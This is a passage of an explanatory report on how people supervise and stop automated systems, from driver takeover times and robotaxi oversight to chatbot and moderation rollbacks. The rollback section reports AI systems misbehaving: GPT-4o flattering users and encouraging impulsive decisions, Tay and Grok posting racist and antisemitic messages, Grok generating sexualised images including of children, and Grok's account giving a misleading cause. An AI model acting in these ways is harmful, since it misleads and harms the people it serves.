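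Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and warn that time budgets based on averages can leave slower drivers too little time for evasive action. The 520 takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.45 seconds, but each is a group average, so the data partly hide the slowest drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020), two of the researchers behind that analysis, note in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual times could have been much longer, and that "collisions are outliers" in the distribution.

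A rough calculation shows how often slow takeovers could occur. It assumes that individual takeover times average 2.7 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.35 seconds, and follow a lognormal distribution, which is common for reaction times and has a long tail of slow responses. About 6 percent of takeovers would then last more than five seconds, 1.2 percent more than seven, and 0.1 percent more than ten. A driver who had to take over within seven seconds once a week would be too late about once every 19 months, or about once every four months if the limit were five seconds.

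Reducing the average reaction time by a few tenths of a second would do little for a driver who is asleep or looking at a phone. Designers can help more by preventing the longest delays or by giving drivers more time to react.

### The time needed after taking over

Takeover time usually ends with the driver's first deliberate use of the wheel or brake. The driver may still have to work out what is happening, check the next lane and steady the car. Liang and colleagues therefore divide the time budget into two parts:

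time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer.

In the stopping-time test, the buffer corresponds to the time an action needs to take effect. Liang and colleagues compared the time budgets that ten studies recommended with the takeover times in those studies. Takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, so more than two-thirds of the average recommended budget of 8.65 seconds was for what happens after the driver has begun to act.

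The six-second figure is a guide to design, since a driver can brake in an emergency with much less time. It also depends on which time budgets the researchers tested. One study recommended 15 seconds after testing 3, 7, 11 and 15, but it could not have recommended 12 because it didn't test that value. In another experiment in the review, four seconds was the shortest time that kept collisions below a preset rate.

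Researchers have often given distracted drivers seven seconds in total to take back control. Some found that drivers still understood the situation poorly after that long. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) reports that simulator studies have also found delayed responses and more aggressive avoidance manoeuvres after a period of automated driving.

A takeover request can also come too early. Drivers who see nothing wrong may treat it as a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues suggest that cars should predict how long each driver will need and adjust the warning time to match. Sensors in the wheel and pedals, and cameras that track the driver's eyes, could supply some of the information, but the methods for estimating a driver's mental state are still immature.

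In 50 of the 109 frontal Autopilot collisions, the hazard was visible for less than five seconds. Even an alarm that sounded as soon as the hazard came into view would have given those drivers much less than the 8.65 seconds that the studies recommend on average. Drivers of Level 2 cars can be relied on to handle such hazards only if they are already watching the road and ready to act.

### The 2023 recall and driver monitoring

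Tesla recalled all its US cars with Autopilot in December 2023, after NHTSA had raised its concerns. The remedy tried to keep drivers attentive while leaving Autopilot's basic division of work unchanged. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to the company, lists five changes:

- an option to switch Autopilot on with a single pull of the stalk, after which steering by accident would turn off the cruise control as well as Autosteer;
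- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and similar controls away from highways;
- closer monitoring just after a driver switches Autopilot on;
- a one-week suspension for drivers whom the system had repeatedly forced off Autopilot for inattention;
- larger and higher warnings on the screen of some models.

By January 2026 Tesla had made the changes to 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

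It is much less clear whether the changes worked. On the day NHTSA closed EA22002, it opened a second inquiry, this one into the remedy. By then it had found 20 crashes in updated cars, of the same three types as before: nine frontal collisions, six losses of grip and five accidental switch-offs. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) records no injuries in these crashes.

Twenty crashes in a little over four months is fewer than five a month, compared with about 17 a month of the same types in the year to August 2023. This may point to an improvement, but the later count was preliminary, some reports would have arrived late, and Tesla did not update every car at once. A fair comparison requires the miles driven on Autopilot with and without the remedy. NHTSA asked Tesla for those figures in May 2024, along with weekly counts of the warnings that drivers received.

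NHTSA also found weaknesses in the remedy. When its engineers covered the camera that watches the driver, they could not find a difference between updated and older cars in when the warnings began. The single-pull option was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change the setting while driving. The option would therefore not help a driver who was confused about which functions were on unless the driver had already found it in a menu.

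Monitoring may do better if it looks for signs of disengagement in the half hour before an emergency instead of the last three seconds. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, by the Volvo researchers Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, examined where participants had looked during the 30 minutes before an obstacle appeared. Those who crashed had tended to look at the road less, stare fixedly ahead, or respond slowly to reminders. An algorithm that combined the three patterns was very good at picking out the drivers who crashed. A car with an eye tracker could run it continuously and limit or switch off the automation for a disengaged driver. The method is based on only 21 crashes, though, and needs testing on other drivers.

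Concern about supervised driving continued in 2026, including about Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which is more capable than Autopilot but also requires supervision. In June, NHTSA began investigating a Texas crash in which a Tesla Model 3 hit a house and killed a resident. The driver told sheriff's deputies that a driver-assistance system had been on, as TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe* (2026) reports, but the system's role is in dispute. In September, a Democratic member of Congress urged NHTSA to act on misuse of Autopilot and FSD, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). Average takeover times of two or three seconds do not apply to drivers who are asleep.

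In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described three more fatal US crashes in which one of the systems was reportedly on. The system being on does not establish that it failed or that the driver had time to prevent the crash. The federal records are partly redacted, which makes both harder for outsiders to determine.

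## Test drivers, remote staff and California's disengagement reports

Companies developing driverless cars hire test drivers to do the supervising that Tesla leaves to its customers. A test driver sits at the wheel, watches the road and takes over if the car goes wrong. California began requiring these companies to report takeovers in 2014, and the reports became one of the largest public records of people stopping an automated system.

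### What counted as a disengagement

A disengagement happens when an automated driving system gives up control or a test driver takes it. California's old rules required companies to report a disengagement when the system detected a failure or when safety required the driver to take control immediately, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies also had to report the cause and circumstances.

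The count therefore mixed two kinds of event. In one, a person stops the system, as when a driver sees the car drifting towards a cyclist and grabs the wheel. In the other, the software detects a problem such as a bad sensor reading and hands over control, so the driver only has to respond to an alert. *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* cites a study of 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes in California that stressed the need to separate the two.

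A disengagement count does not show whether the car would have caused harm if the driver had waited, or whether the driver acted in time. A hazard that the driver overlooked produced no disengagement. The reports also left out commercial services, which run under a "deployment" permit. Waymo, which sells driverless taxi rides, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers.

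### Why companies' rates cannot be compared

The last full year of disengagement reports ran from December 2024 to November 2025. Test cars covered more than 9 million miles in that time, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announcement *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Nearly half of those miles had no driver aboard. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog published figures for three companies in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

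| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Nuro reported 244 disengagements in 157,561 miles, or one every 646 miles, while Zoox drove 94 times as far per disengagement. Consumer Watchdog used the numbers to argue that Nuro's technology was not ready for the public. The numbers cannot establish whether that is true, and the California DMV warns that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

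Each company decides for itself what counts as a disengagement, as The Robot Report points out. Suppose two companies test identical cars for 100,000 miles each, and each company's drivers take control 200 times. One company reports every takeover, which gives 500 miles per disengagement. The other replays each case in a simulator and reports only the ten in which the car would have done something dangerous. That gives 10,000 miles per disengagement, so its cars appear 20 times better even though they are identical.

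Test drivers also take over whenever they feel uncomfortable, so many of their stops are unnecessary. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), by the self-driving car consultant Brad Templeton, recommends simulating what would have happened without the takeover. The simulation might show no problem, a harmless mistake such as leaving the lane on an empty road, or a crash. Companies also test on different roads, and drivers have more reasons to take over in a crowded city centre than in a quiet suburb.

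Even one company's trend is hard to interpret. Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, which could reflect worse software, harder routes or more cautious drivers. Zoox's rate is based on only 20 disengagements, so chance alone could plausibly put its underlying rate anywhere from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement.

### Reaction times in the early filings

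In their early reports to California, companies also had to state how long a driver took to assume control, according to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019). *Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) analysed the first reports, which covered September 2014 to November 2015. Only Mercedes-Benz and Google, whose project later became Waymo, gave usable times. Other companies wrote entries such as "< 1 sec".

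Across 652 system failures, drivers took control after about 0.83 seconds on average. This is far below the mean of 2.72 seconds in the wider research on takeover time, probably because these drivers had trained for the task and were already watching the road. But the 0.83 seconds is measured from when the car alerted the driver, so it excludes the time needed to notice a problem without an alert.

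Reaction times rose slightly as each company's cars covered more miles, which Dixit and colleagues attribute to drivers' growing trust. The correlations were only 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz and 0.16 for Google, so mileage accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation. Drivers also took over more often in months when the system disengaged on its own more often. The researchers again attribute this to trust, although difficult roads or a poor software version could have caused both kinds of disengagement.

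Google's filing came closest to giving a stop rate. The company reported 69 occasions when its drivers took over for safety, and simulated what the car would have done otherwise. In 13 cases, the simulated car hit something. No Google car was at fault in a crash during the period, so by these figures the drivers stopped all 13 failures that would have ended in a collision.

With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 75 percent. The estimate also depends on Google's simulator and on the company's choice of which takeovers to report. In February 2016, soon after the period ended, a Google car driving itself hit another vehicle because its software had wrongly predicted that the other vehicle would give way.

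### The last six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own driving system, was travelling at about 44 miles per hour (71 kilometres per hour). The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras.

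| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes to "bicycle", not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Changes to "other", partly in the path, and plans to steer round | Looking down |
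| 1.2 | Changes to "bicycle", fully in the path; delays braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still delaying | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Steers left |
| 0.7 after impact | Off | Brakes |

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

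Uber had added the one-second delay because its engineers worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. The delay gave the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. Afterward, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision within its preset limits. By then, braking could not do so, and the system first alerted the operator a fifth of a second before impact.

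Volvo's emergency braking might have prevented the death, but Uber turned it off whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done somewhat worse.

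The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. The operator steered about a second after she looked up, which is not especially slow. About 19 minutes earlier, she had taken control three seconds after the system alerted her that it was disengaging. Before the crash she had no useful alert, so she had to notice the hazard by watching the road.

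The operator looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, while her phone streamed a television show. A camera in the car recorded this, but Uber's supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second employee from its test cars. That employee had mainly logged unusual events, but could also have spotted a hazard or reminded the operator to watch the road.

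The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor supervision among the contributing factors. When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car and installed a camera system that sent an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds.

By California's definition, the operator's steering would presumably have counted as a disengagement, just like a takeover that prevented a crash.

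### What California measures now

On 28 April 2026 California dropped the disengagement count and introduced three other measures. Companies must also report crashes and miles driven. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) specifies the permits each measure applies to.

| Measure | What a company reports | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A person takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Tests with a driver; Level 3 cars in public use |
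| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away | Driverless tests and commercial services |
| Hard braking | The car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second, where the speed limit is 35 miles per hour or more | Tests only |

The count of system failures leaves out the precautionary takeovers that inflated the old figures, so it should show how often the technology breaks down. It misses cases where a car drives dangerously while every part works as designed. Uber's system, for example, reported no sensor or system failure on the night of the Tempe crash.

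Immobilisation reports must say how many minutes the car was stationary, what staff tried before someone moved it, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, so they could show how long people take to clear a stuck car. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV previously learned of such incidents only from social media and the news.

Hard braking gives some evidence of needless stops. A car that brakes for no good reason is more likely to be hit from behind, and rear-end collisions made up 58 percent of the self-driving car crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022. Companies must state what kind of object triggered the braking. The hard-braking total will still include many sensible stops, so a low number is not necessarily good.

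None of the three measures covers cases where a test driver takes over because a car with no malfunction is about to do something dangerous. Those takeovers were the most useful part of the old reports for judging human supervision, even though companies counted them inconsistently. California now has better information about technical failures and commercial services, but less about how often people step in.

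Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. A few months of data are too little to establish a trend.

### What remote staff can stop

When nobody is aboard a car, its supervisors may be in an office many miles away. California's rules distinguish between remote drivers, who steer or brake the car in real time, and remote assistants, who give it information or a new goal while it drives itself. An assistant might tell a car held up by roadworks which lane to use. Remote drivers and assistants must both be able to immobilise the car and bring it to a controlled stop.

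Remote assistance works best for a car that is already stationary or has detected that it needs help. If the system misjudges a hazard and doesn't detect its mistake, it sends no request. Uber's system did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, which would hardly have given a remote assistant time to read a message.

Some failures leave little time to react, even for someone watching closely. In October 2021, rounding errors shut down the driving software in a moving Pony.ai test car. The car kept going and hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds.

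A car may also stop correctly and then start again. In October 2023 a human driver struck a pedestrian and knocked them into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car stopped, then moved off and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet (6 metres). An industrial emergency stop would have kept the car still until somebody reset it. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by not showing officials the dragging.

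### The San Francisco blackout

Remote staff can also fall behind when too many cars need help at once. When a power cut on 20 December 2025 put San Francisco's traffic lights out, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets.

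Here the harm came from cars standing still. Stopping briefly at a dead traffic light is reasonable, but a car that stays there can block a fire engine. A remote team that copes on a normal day may be far too small when many cars need help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each need two minutes of help once in ten hours. Requests that arrive evenly would keep between three and four people busy, but the company would need more than 33 people if they all arrived within one hour.

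Since July 2026 companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. That would be much faster than 53 minutes, but a car at 25 miles per hour covers about 335 metres in 30 seconds, so the hotline can help clear obstructions but is too slow to prevent collisions. Officials can also declare an emergency zone that driverless cars must leave and may not enter, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A single order covers every car, so staff do not have to deal with each one separately.

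The new immobilisation count may leave out many of the stops in a blackout like December's. A stop counts only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it, so a car that waits half an hour and then continues by itself would not qualify. The California State Assembly gives the December event as an example of immobilisation, but also notes that the cars eventually completed their trips.

### Tesla's onboard monitors

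When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, an employee called a safety monitor rode in the front passenger seat. The monitor can see the road directly, without depending on a video link or a request from the car, but has no brake pedal and cannot easily reach the steering wheel. The monitor should therefore notice a hazard sooner than a remote assistant would, but has fewer ways to act on it than a test driver at the wheel.

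Crash reports leave out monitors' and drivers' successful stops. California's old disengagement reports would not have included those stops for Tesla's ride service in the state, because they covered only Level 3 systems and above, and the service uses a Level 2 system supervised by a driver at the wheel.

### Taking Waymo's cars off the freeways

A company can also stop its whole fleet from doing something that has repeatedly gone wrong. Waymo's cars had 13 incidents involving construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area during April and May 2026. The company recalled the software and kept its cars off freeways until it could install an update, as Curry reported in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (2026).

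The problem came back after the cars returned to freeways. In November the DMV ordered Waymo off every freeway in California, calling the cars an imminent hazard to public safety (Price, 2026, *California DMV boots Waymo robotaxis off state freeways after string of incidents*). Waymo said the order followed recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*).

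Before April 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. The new rules also let it restrict the roads, hours or number of cars, so it could bar Waymo's cars from freeways without ending its service in the city. Regulators may act sooner when they have a milder option than closing a business.

Waymo then paused freeway driving across the United States. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company had known about problems in construction zones since the spring, so the second halt suggests that its fix was incomplete or that it let the cars back on freeways too soon.

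## Rollbacks of moderation filters, ranking systems and chatbots

In five well-documented failures between 2016 and 2026, companies took from several hours to several months to stop the harm caused by programs that rank posts, remove them or answer users. These delays occurred even though online platforms have the same control over such programs that Waymo has over the software in every car, which allowed it to take its whole fleet off the freeways. A chatbot, for example, stops posting almost as soon as staff switch it off.

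### What a rollback undoes

Platforms have three main ways to undo a failure. Staff can switch off a feature, such as a chatbot's ability to reply in public, restore an earlier version of the software, or reinstate posts that a filter wrongly removed.

Switching off a feature or restoring an old version prevents new harm but does not undo existing harm. Only reinstating what was removed does that, and often only in part, because a post about an election is of little use if it returns after the vote.

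Suppose a faulty filter wrongly removes 1,000 posts an hour from 9 a.m. until staff restore the old filter at 3 p.m. The rollback stops these removals but doesn't restore the 6,000 posts already taken down. If authors appeal one in 30 of the removals and every appeal succeeds, 200 posts are restored and 5,800 stay down, unless staff find and restore the rest themselves.

Staff can delete harmful material after a system publishes it, but this repairs less than reinstatement does, because people have already seen the material and may have copied it.

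### Two chatbots that ran for 16 hours

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American on Twitter, on 23 March 2016. It began posting racist and politically charged messages within hours, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft took Tay offline about 16 hours after launch and blamed a coordinated effort by some users to provoke it. A week later, staff accidentally put it back online during testing, evidently without the deliberate reset that a factory emergency stop requires, and had to take it down again.

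Nine years later Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, ran for almost exactly as long after a bad update. According to xAI's unusually detailed account (2025), a change to the code around the language model added a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025. One encouraged Grok to offend "people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that Grok then produced antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, in some cases without any prompting.

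xAI staff noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July, began investigating, and disabled Grok's replies on X at about 3:13 p.m. xAI does not say what time they noticed, but if it was between 6 a.m. and noon, Grok kept posting for roughly another three to nine hours. Staff ran experiments to find which lines of Grok's instructions had caused the problem. It is unclear how much of this work came before the shutdown, but the sequence resembles the morning at Knight Capital, where staff looked for a cause while the router kept trading. xAI had much less reason to wait, because disabling the replies affected none of its other services and users lose very little by going an afternoon without a chatbot.

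Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reported that evening that xAI had also begun deleting Grok's posts. Much of the public information came from Grok's own account, which is a poor source. Around 3 p.m. Pacific time, a statement from the account attributed the posts to an "earlier model iteration", according to PolitiFact (2025), but xAI later traced them to code that was independent of the model.

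### The GPT-4o update that testers doubted

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

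OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

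Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of them explicitly flagged. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its release checks did not include a test for it. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version.

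OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to act on favourable numbers or on the vague unease of experienced staff. It released the update because of the users' response, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The trial was a weak test for this fault. Users will plausibly give better ratings to a model that tells them what they want to hear, so their approval may have been a symptom of the problem. The operators at Milford Haven were in a similar position when their screens showed a closed valve as open.

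It is harder to judge whether the decision was unreasonable at the time. Testers who spend hours with each new model probably often find something slightly odd, and OpenAI has not published how many such doubts proved unfounded. But delaying a personality update for a week does little harm, so even a modest chance of a real fault would have justified it.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched users' feedback and internal data for two days, and by Sunday they were sure something was wrong. Late that night they made a quick change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, but this only reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday the chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote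 that free users had the old version back and that paying users would get it later, hopefully that day (quoted in Neowin, *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, 2025).

Some users therefore had the faulty model for up to about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Nobody has published an estimate of how many acted on the model's bad advice, and restoring the old model could not undo what they had done.

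OpenAI has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the trial data look good. It also added tests for sycophancy. These changes affect the decision whether to release, and stopping at that point would have prevented all of the harm.

### Facebook's five-month search for a bug

Facebook *down-ranks* some posts, showing them to fewer people instead of deleting them. In October 2021 engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed, the main stream of posts that users see. The software was boosting posts that it should have down-ranked, and accounts that had repeatedly spread misinformation gained up to 30 percent more views. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) drew these details from an internal report.

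The engineers could not find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks and then returned several times, until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. They had first noticed the problem in October, so the fix came between 131 and 161 days later, depending on the exact day.

Restoring the previous month's software would not have helped, because the bug had been introduced in 2019 and had no noticeable effect for two years. A rollback works best when the trouble starts soon after a known change, as it did with GPT-4o. Switching off down-ranking would not have helped either, since the harmful posts would have spread at least as freely without that safeguard.

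Engineers at Meta, Facebook's parent company, wrote in an internal report that the failure had exposed as much as half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks". A Meta spokesperson, Joe Osborne, replied that the bug affected "only a very small number of views", because most posts are not eligible for down-ranking, as The Jakarta Post (2022) reported. These statements could both be true, since a filter can fail across half of all views even if most of the posts viewed are harmless. Neither statement shows how many harmful posts people saw because of the bug.

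### Sexualised images from Grok

Reports that people were using Grok to undress women in photographs began in May 2025. On 29 December X launched an image feature that made such edits easy, and the practice spread rapidly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the following 11 days, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

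The estimate is rough because CCDH used an AI tool to classify a sample and did not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures Grok generated from text descriptions. A more conservative review by The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million posts probably contained sexualised images of women.

French ministers reported Grok to prosecutors on 2 January 2026. The same day, Musk joked on X about a Grok picture of a toaster in a bikini, so he knew of the trend by then. It is less certain whether he knew how bad it had become. On 14 January he said he was unaware of any naked images of minors.

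X restricted the feature in stages. On 9 January it limited image requests to paying subscribers, as Nolan (2026) reported, but others could still use a separate editing button or the Grok app. On 14 January X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying subscribers, according to DW. Paying users could still make such images by other routes after that.

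If Grok produced the images at an even pace, it made about 270,000 a day, and about 1.9 million of CCDH's 3 million appeared between the French complaint and the first restriction. X could have switched off image editing altogether while it worked on a filter, as xAI had switched off Grok's replies the previous July. The delay came mainly from deciding how much to restrict.

Removing the images Grok had already posted was even slower. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, and 29 of them were still accessible on 15 January, according to Holyrood.

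The Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) found that the companies had launched the tool without proper safeguards. The legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) that none of X's three annual risk reports to the EU had assessed Grok. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If so, very few people at the company were responsible for noticing the problem or arguing for a stop.

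Regulators moved more slowly than X. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January and had not closed it by mid-October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The European Commission had not decided its own case by early December.

### How long each company took

| | Launch or fault | First warning | Decision to act | Rollback or fix complete |
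|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | 23 March 2016 | Within hours | By 24 March | 24 March, about 16 hours after launch |
| Facebook ranking | Bug from 2019, visible effect from October 2021 | October 2021 | Not published | 11 March 2022 |
| GPT-4o | 24–25 April 2025 | Testers' doubts before release | 27 April | About 29 April |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | 7 July 2025, 11 p.m. | Morning of 8 July | By 3:13 p.m. on 8 July | Replies off at 3:13 p.m., faulty instructions deleted later |
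| Grok's sexualised images | 29 December 2025 | Similar edits from May 2025, French complaint on 2 January 2026 | 9 January, widened on 14 January | Incomplete |

A faster off switch would have made little difference in any of these cases. Facebook's engineers noticed their problem immediately but spent months diagnosing it. OpenAI monitored its release for two days before it was sure there was a problem, then acted that night. X took a week to use an available partial remedy for Grok's images, even though the problem was public.

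Most of the dates come from the companies, which choose when to say they first noticed a problem. All five failures also became public scandals, so the sample, like accident files, leaves out bad updates that staff quickly reversed.

### Removals and appeals on YouTube

Moderation filters make so many decisions that platforms publish figures on how many are reversed. Each removal of a post is a small automatic stop, and a wrongful removal is a false stop that an appeal can reverse.

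In March 2020 YouTube sent many of its human reviewers home because of the Covid-19 pandemic and let its software remove more videos without a person checking them first. It expected more mistakes, so it generally did not penalize channels for these removals and assigned extra staff to appeals.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | About 6.1 million | About 11.4 million |
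| Removals appealed | About 166,000 | About 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | About 41,000 | About 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

YouTube's removals nearly doubled, while reinstatements almost quadrupled. YouTube had deliberately accepted more wrongful removals so that fewer harmful videos would stay up, particularly those involving violent extremism or danger to children. This can be sensible when missing a harmful video does far more harm than a wrongful removal. By September, however, YouTube was bringing back more human reviewers.

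The software's error rate was presumably between 1.4 and 50 percent, which means that YouTube wrongly removed between 161,000 and 5.6 million videos in three months. That range is too wide to be much use. The low figure counts only the videos that YouTube reinstated, and fewer than 3 percent of removals were appealed. The high figure assumes that the other removals were wrong as often as the appealed ones. It is probably too high, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case.

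Appeals miss errors for several reasons. Some people never notice that their post is gone, don't know they can appeal, or decide that an old post isn't worth the trouble. Down-ranking is especially hard to contest because the post stays up and its author sees only that fewer people respond. Reviewers also sometimes uphold a wrong decision. When a filter wrongly leaves up a harmful post, its author has no reason to appeal. A few reversals don't correct errors, because a platform may reinstate a correctly removed post after changing its rules.

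The EU's Digital Services Act has made figures on reversed moderation decisions more widely available. It requires platforms of every size to tell users why they restricted a post and whether software made the decision. All but the smallest must give users at least six months to complain, and may not let software alone decide complaints. They must also report how many decisions they reversed and estimate the error rate of their automated moderation.

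According to the European Commission, users challenged about 165 million decisions in roughly the first two years of the full rules, and platforms reversed nearly 50 million of them, about 30 percent. These totals combine decisions made by people and by software on very different services, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate for automated filters. Like YouTube's figures, they also leave out everyone who did not complain.

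### Software outages that needed people

Companies also publish reports on website and online service outages. The VOID is a public collection of more than 10,000 software incident reports. In *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024), who heads the VOID, searched these reports for terms such as "automated", "load balancer" and "self-healing". The search produced 459 reports, which Nash narrowed to 189 incidents involving automation. People had to intervene to resolve 75 percent of these incidents, or about 142.

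Automation helped cause some of these outages or hindered the repair, but in other cases it detected the fault or was part of the solution. One of the search terms was "alert", so the sample could include an outage in which the automation only gave staff a correct warning. The 75 percent therefore does not measure how often people had to stop a misbehaving system.

Public outage reports are also weak evidence of how often automation needs human intervention in general. Suppose a company's software has 10,000 small faults in a year and automatically corrects 9,900 of them. The other 100 become publicly reported outages, and people have to fix 75. People would then have been needed for 75 percent of the reported outages but only 0.75 percent of the faults.

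The finding is still good evidence that automation does not remove the need for skilled staff. Nash cites a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued that fixing an automated system can take more knowledge than running it normally. People who step in during an outage face the cases the automation could not handle, sometimes with the automation interfering with their work. But the 75 percent figure measures how often they were needed, not how often they acted in time, and it counts a two-minute outage the same as one that lasted all day.

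## Laboratory experiments on people watching reliable machines

Experiments with planted failures, such as those at Halden and on Volvo's test track, record the misses that outage reports leave out. Psychologists have run similar experiments since the 1940s, mostly on the duller job of watching something that nearly always works and reporting the few times it fails.

### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for signs of German submarines. Although they had trained extensively and had good reason to concentrate, they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written with tank crews in mind.

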